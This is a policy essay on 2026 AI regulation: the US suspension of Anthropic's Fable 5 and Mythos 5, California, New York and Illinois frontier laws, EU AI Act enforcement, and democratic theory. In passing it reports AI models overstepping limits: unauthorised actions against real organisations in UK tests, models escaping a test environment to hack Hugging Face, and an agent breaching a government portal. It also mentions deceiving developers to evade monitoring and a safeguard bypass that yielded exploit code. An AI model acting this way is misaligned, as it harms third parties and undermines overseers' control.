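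On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable has much stronger safeguards against helping hackers. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable beforehand and approved its release (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026).

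Three days later, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, sent the company a letter requiring a licence before either model could be used by foreign nationals anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own foreign staff in the United States. The letter threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for non-compliance. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality immediately, so it shut both models off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

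The concern came from a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that when the company tried to reproduce this, several less capable models found the same flaws, and all eight that it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. If so, withdrawing Fable did very little to keep these capabilities from attackers. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also asked the government to lift the restrictions.

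Lutnick cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first was the 2018 law, which lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, a power it had never used before. The second was a regulation on goods that might end up with the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

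Mayer Brown points to several weaknesses in this reasoning. Fable's users send it questions over the internet and get answers back, but they don't receive the model. The Commerce Department had said in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely in this way was not an export. A bill then before Congress would have given the department power over remote access, which suggests that its supporters thought the department lacked it, although legislators sometimes write a bill just to remove doubt. The regulation on military intelligence also names particular countries, so it is a strange basis for cutting off users in Canada or Britain.

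Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with staff in Canada and a product built on Fable, took these arguments to court. The company argued that the directive exceeded the government's powers under the 2018 law, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5 ban* (2026). The Next Web (2026) reports that it filed its complaint on 23 June, asked the judge to cancel the directive and signalled that it would seek an injunction.

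The government began to relax the controls while the case was still in its early stages. On 26 June Lutnick let selected American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure use Mythos again, and on 30 June he withdrew the remaining controls. He referred to a new evaluation of the risk that the models would be diverted, in a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). Anthropic restored Fable for all users on 1 July.

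In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99% of the time but also refused more harmless coding requests. It had promised to give officials earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, to tell them quickly about serious ways around those safeguards, and to supply staff and computing power for joint research. DW cites a letter, seen by Reuters, in which Lutnick said he had lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed to terms of this kind. Some of the promises continued earlier work, so it is hard to tell how much the government gained by imposing the restrictions.

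Legion dropped its lawsuit once its access returned. Its lawyer, Diana Shutzer, said in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* that the case was about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". No judge ruled on that question, so another developer could receive the same kind of letter without knowing whether it was lawful.

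### A voluntary review with a confidential framework

The letter was legally compatible with Order 14409. The order's disclaimer covers only its own section on frontier models, and another clause preserves every power that agencies have under other laws. But developers now had a new reason to cooperate. On 26 June another developer previewed its next models to the government and, at the government's request, released them first to a small group of partners. Fortune reports that officials worked closely with OpenAI before GPT-5.6 debuted on 9 July, and that Google gave them a cybersecurity model before announcing it on 21 July.

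Critics disagreed about whether the order did too little or too much. Senator Bernie Sanders said it did almost nothing to protect Americans. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, described the way the administration was applying it as "de facto licensing". Both complaints have some force, since developers may refuse a review, but what happened to Anthropic in June gives them a reason not to.

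Officials finished the framework for these reviews by the August deadline but declined to publish it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The order classified the tests and the threshold used to decide which models are covered, but not the framework. An official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

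The public knows the framework's contents only through people who attended the briefings. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), they say it covers only closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. A covered model must also have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks, but the framework does not clearly define either condition. During the review, developers keep the model in a high-security environment, log who uses it and limit employees' access. Officials from several agencies take part and have encouraged companies to submit models that are nearly ready for release.

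The limit on employees' access could be valuable. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, notes that many earlier proposals overlooked companies' own use of unreleased models, and OpenAI's recent escapes partly involved such a model. But a review that starts when a model is nearly finished comes too late to prevent an escape during training. The order's threshold also covers only cyber abilities, so a model unusually good at biology but ordinary at hacking might never qualify.

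Excluding open models is harder to defend on safety grounds. A developer can switch off a dangerous closed model, as Anthropic did in June, but not the downloaded copies of an open one, so a check before release matters more for open models. The exclusion does spare smaller developers a burden, and an American review could do little about Chinese models. Some developers of open models still worried that customers would prefer closed models that appeared to have government approval.

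On 9 September Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other groups, including the progressive Center for American Progress and the free-market Americans for Prosperity, asked the president to publish the White House framework for testing AI models. The groups accepted that the government might have to withhold some parts for security. They argued that Congress needed to see the rest to write a law, and that a framework known only to the largest companies could entrench those companies. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported the next day that the White House had still not released the framework.

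On 29 September, the day of the six-company accord, the president signed a further order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that the vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

### Speed, secrecy and fairness

Speed is the best argument for executive action. The Commerce Department stopped the use of two models on the day it sent its letter. An Illinois prosecutor who believed a model was dangerous would have to go to court, and the state's audits don't begin until 2028. If the Amazon report had described a way to make Fable attack power grids, a delay of even a week might have been disastrous. Officials could not be sure on 12 June that the problem was minor, and a short suspension made by mistake usually does much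 less harm than letting a catastrophe happen.

The executive also has information that legislators and companies lack. Intelligence agencies may know which foreign hackers are trying to misuse a model and what those hackers still can't do. A public list of the abilities that worry the NSA could help them, so there is a good case for classifying the benchmark. That case does not extend to the steps of the 30-day review, the protections for a company's secrets or the way officials choose the "trusted partners" who get early access, because knowing these details wouldn't help anyone write malicious code.

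A government power to act before giving reasons is easier to accept if the reasons follow soon. In June, Anthropic learned the details mostly through almost daily meetings with officials, while customers such as Legion learned them from the news. The government named no standard that Fable had failed, so Anthropic could not tell in advance what would satisfy officials, and rivals did not know whether their own models would be next. Anthropic supports giving the government power to block unsafe releases, but asked for a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

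Secrecy also makes it hard to rule out favouritism. Relations between the administration and Anthropic had broken down early in 2026, when the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February the Department of War declared the company a supply-chain risk. The letter of 12 June then singled out Anthropic over a weakness that the company believed other models shared, and some observers suspected a grudge.

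The government may have had innocent reasons for the controls. Anthropic had warned that Mythos was unusually good at hacking, so officials had reason to worry about its models before anyone else's. The government also lifted the controls within three weeks and asked another developer to limit a release, which it would have had less reason to do if it had only wanted to hurt Anthropic. The public evidence doesn't establish the motive. Published criteria would help in either case, because outsiders could compare how officials treated similar models and an honest official could answer the accusation.

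The arrangement may also favour the largest developers, including Anthropic. Three of them commented on the draft framework, while companies that officials did not invite to the August briefing had to rely on leaks. Ropes & Gray note that the classified criteria also don't go through the public comment that usually accompanies federal standards. Public comment lets small developers object to a rule, which they can't do here because they don't know what the criteria are.

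### China's ministries and Britain's institute

In China, where the courts cannot stop the executive, ministries can go far in regulating AI. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, published draft rules on generative AI in April 2023. It issued the final version with six other government bodies that July, and the rules took effect on 15 August. Companies offering services that could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and register their algorithms with the regulator. By the end of 2024 the regulator had registered about 300 generative AI services. No American agency has comparable power over the release of chatbots.

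The ministries had some legislative basis for the rules, which draw on earlier statutes about cybersecurity, data and personal information. They also changed the draft in response to some objections. The draft had made companies responsible for the accuracy of their training data, while the final rules require companies to take effective steps to improve it and exempt research that doesn't reach the public. But Chinese courts cannot strike down a ministry's rule, and no opposition party can make the regulator defend one. A ministry that can act quickly against dangerous models can also use that power against speech it dislikes. The 2023 rules focus far more on political content than on catastrophic risk, and require services to uphold "core socialist values".

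Britain has relied on expertise instead of compulsion. It set up an AI Safety Institute in 2023, now called the AI Security Institute, to test frontier models, but gave it no statutory power to demand access to them. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, trace this to a long-standing British preference for regulating how people use AI instead of the technology. The Labour government elected in 2024 promised to legislate on the most advanced models, but Britain still had no such law in late 2026. Ritchie and colleagues propose a flexible regulator for the most advanced AI development.

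The institute has achieved a good deal without a law. It helped test Fable's safeguards before release, and in summer 2026 it reported that two leading models had taken 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The institute had given the models internet access and turned off important safeguards, so the count doesn't show how they behave in ordinary use. Publishing the findings was still a sign of independence, because they embarrassed the institute and the companies whose cooperation it needs.

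But a developer that dislikes the institute's findings can release its model anyway, or stop sharing models with the institute. The institute also depends on decisions in Washington. The June directive barred every foreign national from Fable and Mythos, with no exception for the British government's testers.

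## What do the AI safety laws already passed require, and what have they changed?

The EU's AI Act is the strongest law so far to deal with catastrophic AI risk. Since 2 August 2026 it has let the European Commission, the EU's executive, demand access to a frontier model and fine a developer that refuses, a power that Britain's AI Security Institute lacks. California, New York and Illinois have passed narrower laws, which mainly require developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. All three let each developer decide how much risk is acceptable.

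### The main provisions

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which models | Over 10²⁵ training operations, or chosen by the AI Office | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations |
| Who has the full duties | Any company offering such a model in the EU | Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million | Same as California | Same as California |
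| Main duties | Test models, assess and reduce risks, report incidents, keep models secure | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish a report with each new model | As California, plus a disclosure statement every two years | As California, plus a yearly disclosure statement and audit |
| Incident deadline | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Same as New York |
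| Highest penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Enforcer | The Commission's AI Office | Attorney general | Attorney general and a new office in the financial regulator | Attorney general and the emergency management agency |
| Start | Duties in August 2025, enforcement in August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits in 2028 |

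The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large developer's framework to address ten subjects, including the risks from using its models internally. If the developer materially changes the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and the reasons for the change. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must also send the state's emergency office a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use. The developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or punish safety staff who report a serious danger to the authorities. Developers below the revenue threshold have lighter duties but must also report incidents.

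The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the final text of the state's law, copies most of this. It is slightly stricter about frameworks, which must describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject, while California requires them to describe only how the developer "approaches" it. New York's new office can also write additional rules.

The EU's duties are broader and vaguer, and the Code of Practice supplies the detail. The duties also cover many more harms. According to CSIS, a developer under the EU rules must report a single death within ten days and a serious cybersecurity breach within five, while all three state laws use the Illinois act's much higher threshold for a catastrophe.

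South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, also requires developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations to assess and reduce risks and prepare for incidents. But the highest fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), which is too small to change any frontier developer's plans, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

The American deadlines apply to very few incidents. A developer must report the theft of its model weights or a loss of control only if somebody dies or is injured. The OpenAI agent that breached Australia's Medicare portal apparently hurt nobody, so even a 72-hour deadline might not have applied. One other category could cover such cases. It requires a report when a model, outside a test, deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The developer is the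 first to judge whether the risk has risen, and it has an obvious reason to decide that it hasn't.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's first attempt, Senator Scott Wiener's Senate Bill 1047, was much stronger. It passed the legislature in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes both that bill and its replacement.

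| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, enacted in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Safety protocol, security measures and the ability to shut the model down completely | No specific measures |
| Before release | No release if the model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm | A published report, whatever the risk |
| Outside audit | Required | Optional |
| Regulator | A new Board of Frontier Models | No new board |
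| Owners of computing clusters | Had to check whether customers were training a covered model | No duties |
| Highest penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, then 30% | $1 million |

For a model that took $1 billion of computing to train, the first penalty under SB 1047 could have reached $100 million, a hundred times the maximum under SB 53. But SB 1047's penalty would have applied when a model caused harm or put public safety in imminent danger, while a developer can violate SB 53 just by filing a report late.

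Newsom wrote in his veto message that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that SB 1047 did not take into account whether a model was used in a risky setting. But he agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe, and he asked a group of experts for advice. Their June 2025 report recommended greater transparency, incident reporting and independent evaluation.

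SB 53 does little to address the governor's objection about small models. It keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations and reserves its main duties for companies with large revenues. The burden on developers changed far more than the choice of models covered, which suggests that the burden mattered more to the bill's fate. A more generous reading is that a disclosure law aimed at the wrong models does less damage than a licensing law would.

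Legislators weakened SB 53 further before it passed. Earlier versions would have required audits from 2030, covered companies with revenue above $100 million and allowed penalties of up to $10 million. They would also have protected contractors who reported dangers, and contractors can include the outside experts who test models. Late amendments made some types of incident reportable only if they caused actual harm. Developers were spared from reporting many harmless events, but the change also removed some early warnings that could help a state prevent a disaster.

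These concessions won over part of the industry. Anthropic supported SB 53, contrasting its disclosure rules with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups still opposed it unless legislators made more changes, and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed it outright. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, his signing statement presented it as a blueprint for other states.

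New York soon modeled its law on California's. Its legislature had passed a RAISE Act with penalties of up to $10 million, rising to $30 million for repeat violations. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace all of it with California's text. She said she wanted changes because the bill lacked "adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The compromise used much of California's wording but kept the 72-hour deadline. Illinois then copied the structure and added the audits that California had dropped.

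### Complying without saying much

A developer can comply with SB 53 by publishing a framework that commits it to very little. According to the committee's analysis, the bill sets no particular standards for what companies disclose. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025, which predates the law, set a weak standard for the risk of losing control of a model. Before release, xAI required a model to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. An official could learn little from even a much better score about whether the model could escape its developer's control.

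SB 53 requires a developer to describe its thresholds, but the thresholds don't have to be sensible. Companies can also benefit from being vague, because one that promises a particular test and skips it risks a $1 million penalty, while one that promises only to consider suitable tests has made almost no commitment it could break.

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI denied breaking the law, arguing that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were meant only for models that could also act on their own for long periods. The dispute concerned a legal duty as well as OpenAI's reputation, which would have been the only issue before 2026. However, only the attorney general can take such a case to court, and the framework's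 unclear drafting gave OpenAI a defence.

Publishing a weak framework still has some value, because it lets anyone read and criticise details such as xAI's threshold. New York's rule-writing office could also ask for more detail from 2027. An Illinois auditor will be less help, because a company can fully comply with a weak framework.

### What the public can see in California

Outsiders cannot yet count the incidents that developers have reported to California. SB 53 exempts the reports from the state's public records law, and the emergency office does not have to publish its first anonymised summary until January 2027. New York's first summary is due in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029. A yearly total without company names will not show which developers have repeated accidents, though it is reasonable to keep some details secret because a report might explain how to repeat an attack.

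The summaries will also be hard to interpret. If California's office reports no critical incidents in 2026, developers may have avoided them, missed them or decided they fell outside the narrow definition. Reviewing how companies classified borderline cases would help distinguish these explanations, but the law does not require the office to do so.

The most visible results of SB 53 are documents, and the main developers already published similar ones. There is little public evidence of enforcement. The state can impose a penalty only by winning a civil case, which would create a public record. The law does not expressly allow officials to stop a release while they investigate.

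### The European AI Office since August 2026

The EU's duties for advanced models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission had no power to enforce them for the first year. In July 2026, shortly before that year ended, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left their test environment and hacked Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). According to the same article, published on the Chinese business site Yicai, the Commission's AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate models, order a company to fix problems and impose fines. It has also opened channels for complaints from the public, for companies that build on others' models and for whistleblowers.

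On 24 August, three weeks after its new powers took effect, the office sent developers its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. When a journalist asked about OpenAI's agents on 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier replied that developers should "get their house in order" and that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously publicly mentioned a recall in connection with specific incidents.

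A request for information is an early step, because the office has to gather evidence before it can prove a breach. Four months without a known fine is therefore weak evidence of either failure or success, especially since outsiders don't know whether the requests made any developer change a model.

Regnier also said that the AI Act was "fully enforced", which was an exaggeration. A package of amendments called the AI Omnibus has postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, until December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The dates for frontier model duties did not change, so the delay hardly affects the part of the Act that deals with catastrophic risks.

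The EU's power to withdraw a model from the market probably matters more to a large developer than its fines do. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of global turnover or €15 million. Three per cent of annual turnover is about 11 days of sales, far more than the American states can impose. But if the EU had only a one-in-ten chance of catching and punishing a breach, the expected fine would fall to about one day of sales. A company forced out of the EU market loses its revenue there for as long as the ban lasts.

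A recall from the European market can't stop a model from escaping before it goes on sale. The models that attacked Hugging Face did so during testing. To guard against such cases, the office would need to learn early about a developer's tests and security, and most of that work happens in the United States.

### Cost and fragmentation

Trade groups argued that SB 53 could punish a paperwork mistake with a $1 million fine, and that a company might not know all the facts within 15 days of discovering an incident. They asked for at least 60 days to correct violations. The final law has no grace period, but the penalty depends on how serious the violation is. A developer can also amend its first report, and a reasonable statement made in good faith does not count as misleading. A company with $500 million in revenue can afford to write these documents, especially if it already publishes similar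 ones.

The groups had a stronger point about secrecy. Regular reports on the dangers of unreleased models would be valuable to hackers and foreign governments, and a state emergency office may be easier to break into than a frontier developer. SB 53 requires the office to limit access to those who need the information, but it cannot guarantee that the office will succeed.

Lawyers disagree about how much trouble the separate state laws cause. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes "an emerging patchwork", and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls New York's version "another unique state standard". But Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the three laws are similar enough to form a national standard in practice.

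For now the second view is closer to the truth. The laws use almost the same definitions, and a developer can meet all three states' ordinary deadlines by reporting every incident to each of them within 72 hours. It still has to deal with several offices and file separate disclosure statements in New York and Illinois, but that is a small burden for a company of this size. Fragmentation would become expensive if one state required a safety test that another state's rules made difficult, or if dozens of states began writing their own definitions. American and European law already differ more than the state laws do, because a developer selling in the EU must consider risks to fundamental rights as well as catastrophes.

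### Computing thresholds and weak regulators

Training computation is an imperfect guide to danger. As training becomes more efficient, new models below the threshold may be as capable as older ones above it. California's trade groups pointed to DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose comparatively cheap models rivalled those of much larger firms. They also objected to the revenue threshold, since a small company can build a dangerous model, and the governor's experts had warned against such thresholds.

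It can also be hard for a journalist to tell which models the laws cover, and therefore whether a developer has broken them. CSIS reports that in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI tracked only three models above 10²⁶ operations, two from xAI and one from OpenAI, and about fifteen more above the EU's threshold. On that count, the state laws would have covered two companies. But Anthropic had told California's legislators that SB 53 would apply to developers like itself. Companies seldom publish how much computation they use, so Epoch AI has to estimate it and may miss models.

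Still, a threshold based on computation is practical because a developer can estimate the computation before training begins and prepare to comply, but can test a model's abilities only once it exists. Universities and start-ups can also see that they are far below the threshold. The sensible remedy is to revise the threshold often. The EU's AI Office can extend the rules to a smaller model itself, but California's Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions each year, starting in January 2027, and the legislature has to adopt them.

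Regulators also have few people to do the work. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). They have to understand models from companies that employ thousands of people and release new versions several times a year. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight EU governments had told the Commission which national body would act as its contact point. This delay affects high-risk systems more than frontier models, which the AI Office supervises directly.

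New York and Illinois will partly address the problem of capacity by charging large developers for the cost of running their laws, so neither state's office has to compete with schools and hospitals for that money. Whistleblowers and auditors can also find problems that a small office would miss. But somebody in government still has to judge whether an auditor was careful or a whistleblower is right, and people able to do that can earn far more at a frontier developer.

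### What the laws added to existing practice

California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that safety frameworks were already an industry practice among the major developers, but they wanted a law because some companies disclosed too little. Anthropic similarly wrote that the bill would formalise what it and many other developers already did. A new framework published in 2026 is therefore poor evidence that the law improved safety, unless the company had previously refused to publish one or the new framework is better than its last.

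Under California's SB 53, a large developer can no longer abandon its safety framework without breaking the law, and it may face a penalty for ignoring the framework. Anthropic argued that, without the law, competition could push developers to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. SB 53 makes it harder for a company to gain an advantage over rivals by disclosing less. It does much less to stop a company from gaining one by testing less, because the company can choose modest tests and disclose them accurately.

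SB 53 also does not prevent a developer from withdrawing an important promise. In February 2026, over a month after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause training. A developer making such a change must publish the new framework and its reasons for the change, but does not need anyone's permission. The state can enforce only the framework that currently applies.

Other duties are newer than the frameworks. Until recently, developers had no general legal deadline for reporting AI incidents to California and no duty to send the state regular summaries of the risks from models used only by their own staff. Those summaries could matter a great deal, because a model may be dangerous months before its release. The EU's power to demand access is also new. All these duties are less than two years old, and most of the information they produce is confidential, so nobody can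 yet measure their effect on risk.

The state laws have had a clearer effect on other legislation. New York and Illinois borrowed from California's law, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that a federal discussion draft closely followed all three states' laws. Legislators can now build on a text that at least one leading developer has accepted, and strengthen it as Illinois did with audits.

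The sponsors of the three state laws do not think the laws are enough. On 3 September 2026, in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026), five of them called on developers to agree on a way to slow down together and to let outsiders verify it. They described such coordinated efforts as "likely the only mechanisms capable of preventing" a catastrophe. They still wanted stronger government action, but expected AI to advance faster than governments could act. Politicians usually have reason to praise laws they have just passed, so their doubts carry more weight. They were asking for another voluntary agreement between companies eight months after California's law took effect and before New York's or Illinois's had.

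## What does democratic deliberation add?

If developers slowed down together, as the five state legislators asked them to, the public would get some of the protection of a law without waiting for one. Many political philosophers would still object to leaving the decision to the companies. They value democratic deliberation, in which representatives or citizens exchange reasons in public before making a collective decision that binds everyone. They defend it on four separate grounds: equality, knowledge, public reasons and freedom.

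To compare the routes fairly, suppose a company, a president and a legislature each adopt the same rule: nobody may release a frontier model until outside testers have checked whether it could help a novice make a biological weapon. Suppose also that existing law allows the president to impose this rule, and that developers obey it equally well in all three cases. The cases then differ only in who made the decision and how.

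### Treating people who disagree as equals

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argues in *Law and Disagreement* (1999) that legislation earns respect because people disagree. Applied to the testing rule, his argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A dangerous release would put everyone at risk, so people need one common rule.
2. They disagree in good faith about how much risk is worth taking, and nobody can prove the answer to everyone else's satisfaction.
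3. A procedure treats people as equals only if it gives each person's view equal weight.
4. An elected assembly that votes by majority comes close to doing this.
5. Therefore, people who lose the vote have a reason to accept the result that they would lack if a few people had simply decided for them.

Thomas Christiano argues in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008) that good intentions are no substitute for an equal say. Everyone judges common problems partly from their own experience and tends to favour their own interests without noticing. A benevolent ruler would do this too, and his subjects could not see whether he was treating them as equals, whereas citizens of a democracy can see that they have equal votes.

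Democratic deliberation gives the public a say that a company's promise does not, even if the promise is a good one. An executive decides what to promise, and a farmer in Nebraska who has never used the product has no part in the decision. Customers can go elsewhere and shareholders can vote, but people with more money have more influence. OpenAI wrote in a June 2026 proposal that democratic governments must ultimately set the rules, and that no one lab or company should decide the pace of AI. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) goes through that proposal line by line.

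A president does better, because every adult citizen could vote in the election. But about half of those who voted in 2024 chose someone other than Donald Trump, and they have no part in decisions he makes alone. In Congress, the losing side still holds seats and votes on every bill. But California's two senators represent about 39 million people and Wyoming's two represent fewer than 600,000, so Waldron's argument supports Congress less strongly than it would support a fairly apportioned assembly.

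A model released in California could also harm people in Kenya, who cannot vote for Congress, and people not yet born. This weakens any national legislature's claim to decide how to handle a worldwide risk. It does not strengthen the case for leaving the decision to companies or the president, since they leave out the same people and many Americans too. In *The democratization of global AI governance and the role of tech companies* (2024), Eva Erman and Markus Furendal concluded that technology companies can strengthen transparency and accountability but lack the right kind of authority to make global governance democratic.

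Treaties give foreigners some say through their own governments, and Connected by Data's *Citizens' Track on AI* is campaigning to make citizen deliberation central to international AI governance. Future people cannot vote, but a legislature can at least be slower to permit actions that later legislatures could not undo, such as publishing a dangerous model's weights.

### What a legislature adds to an elected president

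Presidents also win elections, so the case for legislation has to rest on things a legislature has and a president's office lacks, such as an organised opposition. In November 2026 Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate, while a Republican remains president. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that lawmakers have promised to investigate AI companies, data centres and the White House's ties to the industry. The president's own staff have little reason to look into those ties. Rivalry can also hinder oversight, and some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against a special House panel on AI because it would take work from their own committees.

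Legislators can also question people in public and demand an answer. In the inquiry that led to *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), Britain's Joint Committee on Human Rights heard evidence on matters such as facial recognition and the profiling of prisoners. The committee called on the government to act, and ministers had two months to respond. A company can also hold a consultation, but it can stop considering people's views at any time.

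Legislating also leaves a public record, as Colorado's AI Act of 2024 shows. The law addresses discrimination by AI systems used to help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. It has little to do with catastrophic risk, but its history is unusually easy to follow. BSA (2024), a software trade group, proposed that companies using such systems be responsible only for risks they introduced themselves. The marked-up text is on the legislature's website, where anyone can compare it with what legislators later did. Three developers commented on the White House's confidential review framework, but outsiders can't make the same comparison there.

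Finally, legislators can change part of a proposal without defeating all of it. The Colorado Senate's *Senate Committee of Reference Amendment* (2024) replaced everything in the AI bill after its formal opening. People who object to a draft executive order can only advise the president to change it. But amendments don't always make a law safer. California's legislators amended SB 53 to remove outside audits.

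A president could adopt some of these practices by having an agency put a draft rule out for public comment. Khan argues that such consultation stops an agency that keeps revising its rules from coming under the industry's control. But a president in a hurry can skip consultation where Congress has not required it.

Legislatures often bargain more than they deliberate. In 2025, consumer advocates told a Colorado legislative committee that they strongly supported a bill to reduce the AI Act's burden on businesses while keeping its protections against discrimination. Industry pressure then influenced negotiations over the weekend, according to Tech Policy Press' *In Delaying Its AI Law, Colorado Shows Tech Lobby's Power*, and legislators delayed the act. The following year, a working group chosen by the governor, which included the head of the state's Chamber of Commerce, unanimously agreed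 on a replacement, according to The Sum & Substance's *Working group reaches consensus on fixes to Colorado AI regulations*.

The resulting law was weaker. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) explains that the new law dropped the duty to avoid algorithmic discrimination and relied on existing discrimination law. Companies that use these systems also no longer need a detailed risk policy or a lengthy impact assessment. Waldron's argument still holds despite this sort of bargaining, because legislators had equal votes on the final text. The bargaining is a bigger problem for arguments that depend on members listening to one another.

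### Finding mistakes that experts miss

Hélène Landemore, a political scientist at Yale, defends democracy in *Democratic Reason* (2013) on the grounds that large, varied groups often make good decisions. Her argument can be put like this:

1. Some answers to political questions are better than others.
2. People with different backgrounds make different mistakes, so they can correct one another.
3. Nobody knows in advance whose experience will matter, so the safest course is to include many kinds of people.
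4. Therefore, a large and varied assembly that discusses a problem and votes will often decide better than a small group of the ablest experts.

Suppose five experts examine the testing rule, and each has a 30% chance of noticing a particular flaw. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one notices it is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. If they all trained in the same place and would miss the same things, the probability stays at 30%. For forty legislators who each have only a 5% chance, independently of one another, the probability is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87%.

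This works for flaws that a non-specialist could notice, such as a rule that ignores models used only by a company's own staff. It doesn't work for a mistake in the biology of a test, because each legislator's chance of noticing it may be close to zero, and adding more legislators hardly helps. Someone who does notice a flaw must also convince the others. Landemore draws on a theorem by Lu Hong and Scott Page in which varied groups outperform groups of the best individual problem-solvers, but the theorem assumes that everyone agrees on what counts as a better solution. Legislators often disagree about this when they decide how much risk to accept.

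In *Against Democracy* (2016), the philosopher Jason Brennan objects that most voters know very little about politics and reason about it badly. Majority voting magnifies voters' competence or incompetence. If 101 people each independently have a 60% chance of choosing the better of two options, the majority will choose it about 98% of the time, but this falls to about 2% if each person's chance is 40%. Brennan thinks voters make systematic errors, which do not cancel out, and that people have a right not to be subject to incompetent decisions on serious matters. He would consider giving more power to people who know more.

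Many of the people who know most about AI work for the companies that a rule would restrain. Self-regulation relies on those companies' knowledge, but also on their judgement of a risk they profit from taking. Brennan's argument therefore supports an independent expert body more than it supports self-regulation. The argument also applies less directly to representatives, who can spend weeks on a bill and call witnesses, than to voters, who have little reason to study a question they will hardly influence. The non-specialists on the Cambridge review board reached a workable decision by taking time to study the question and calling witnesses.

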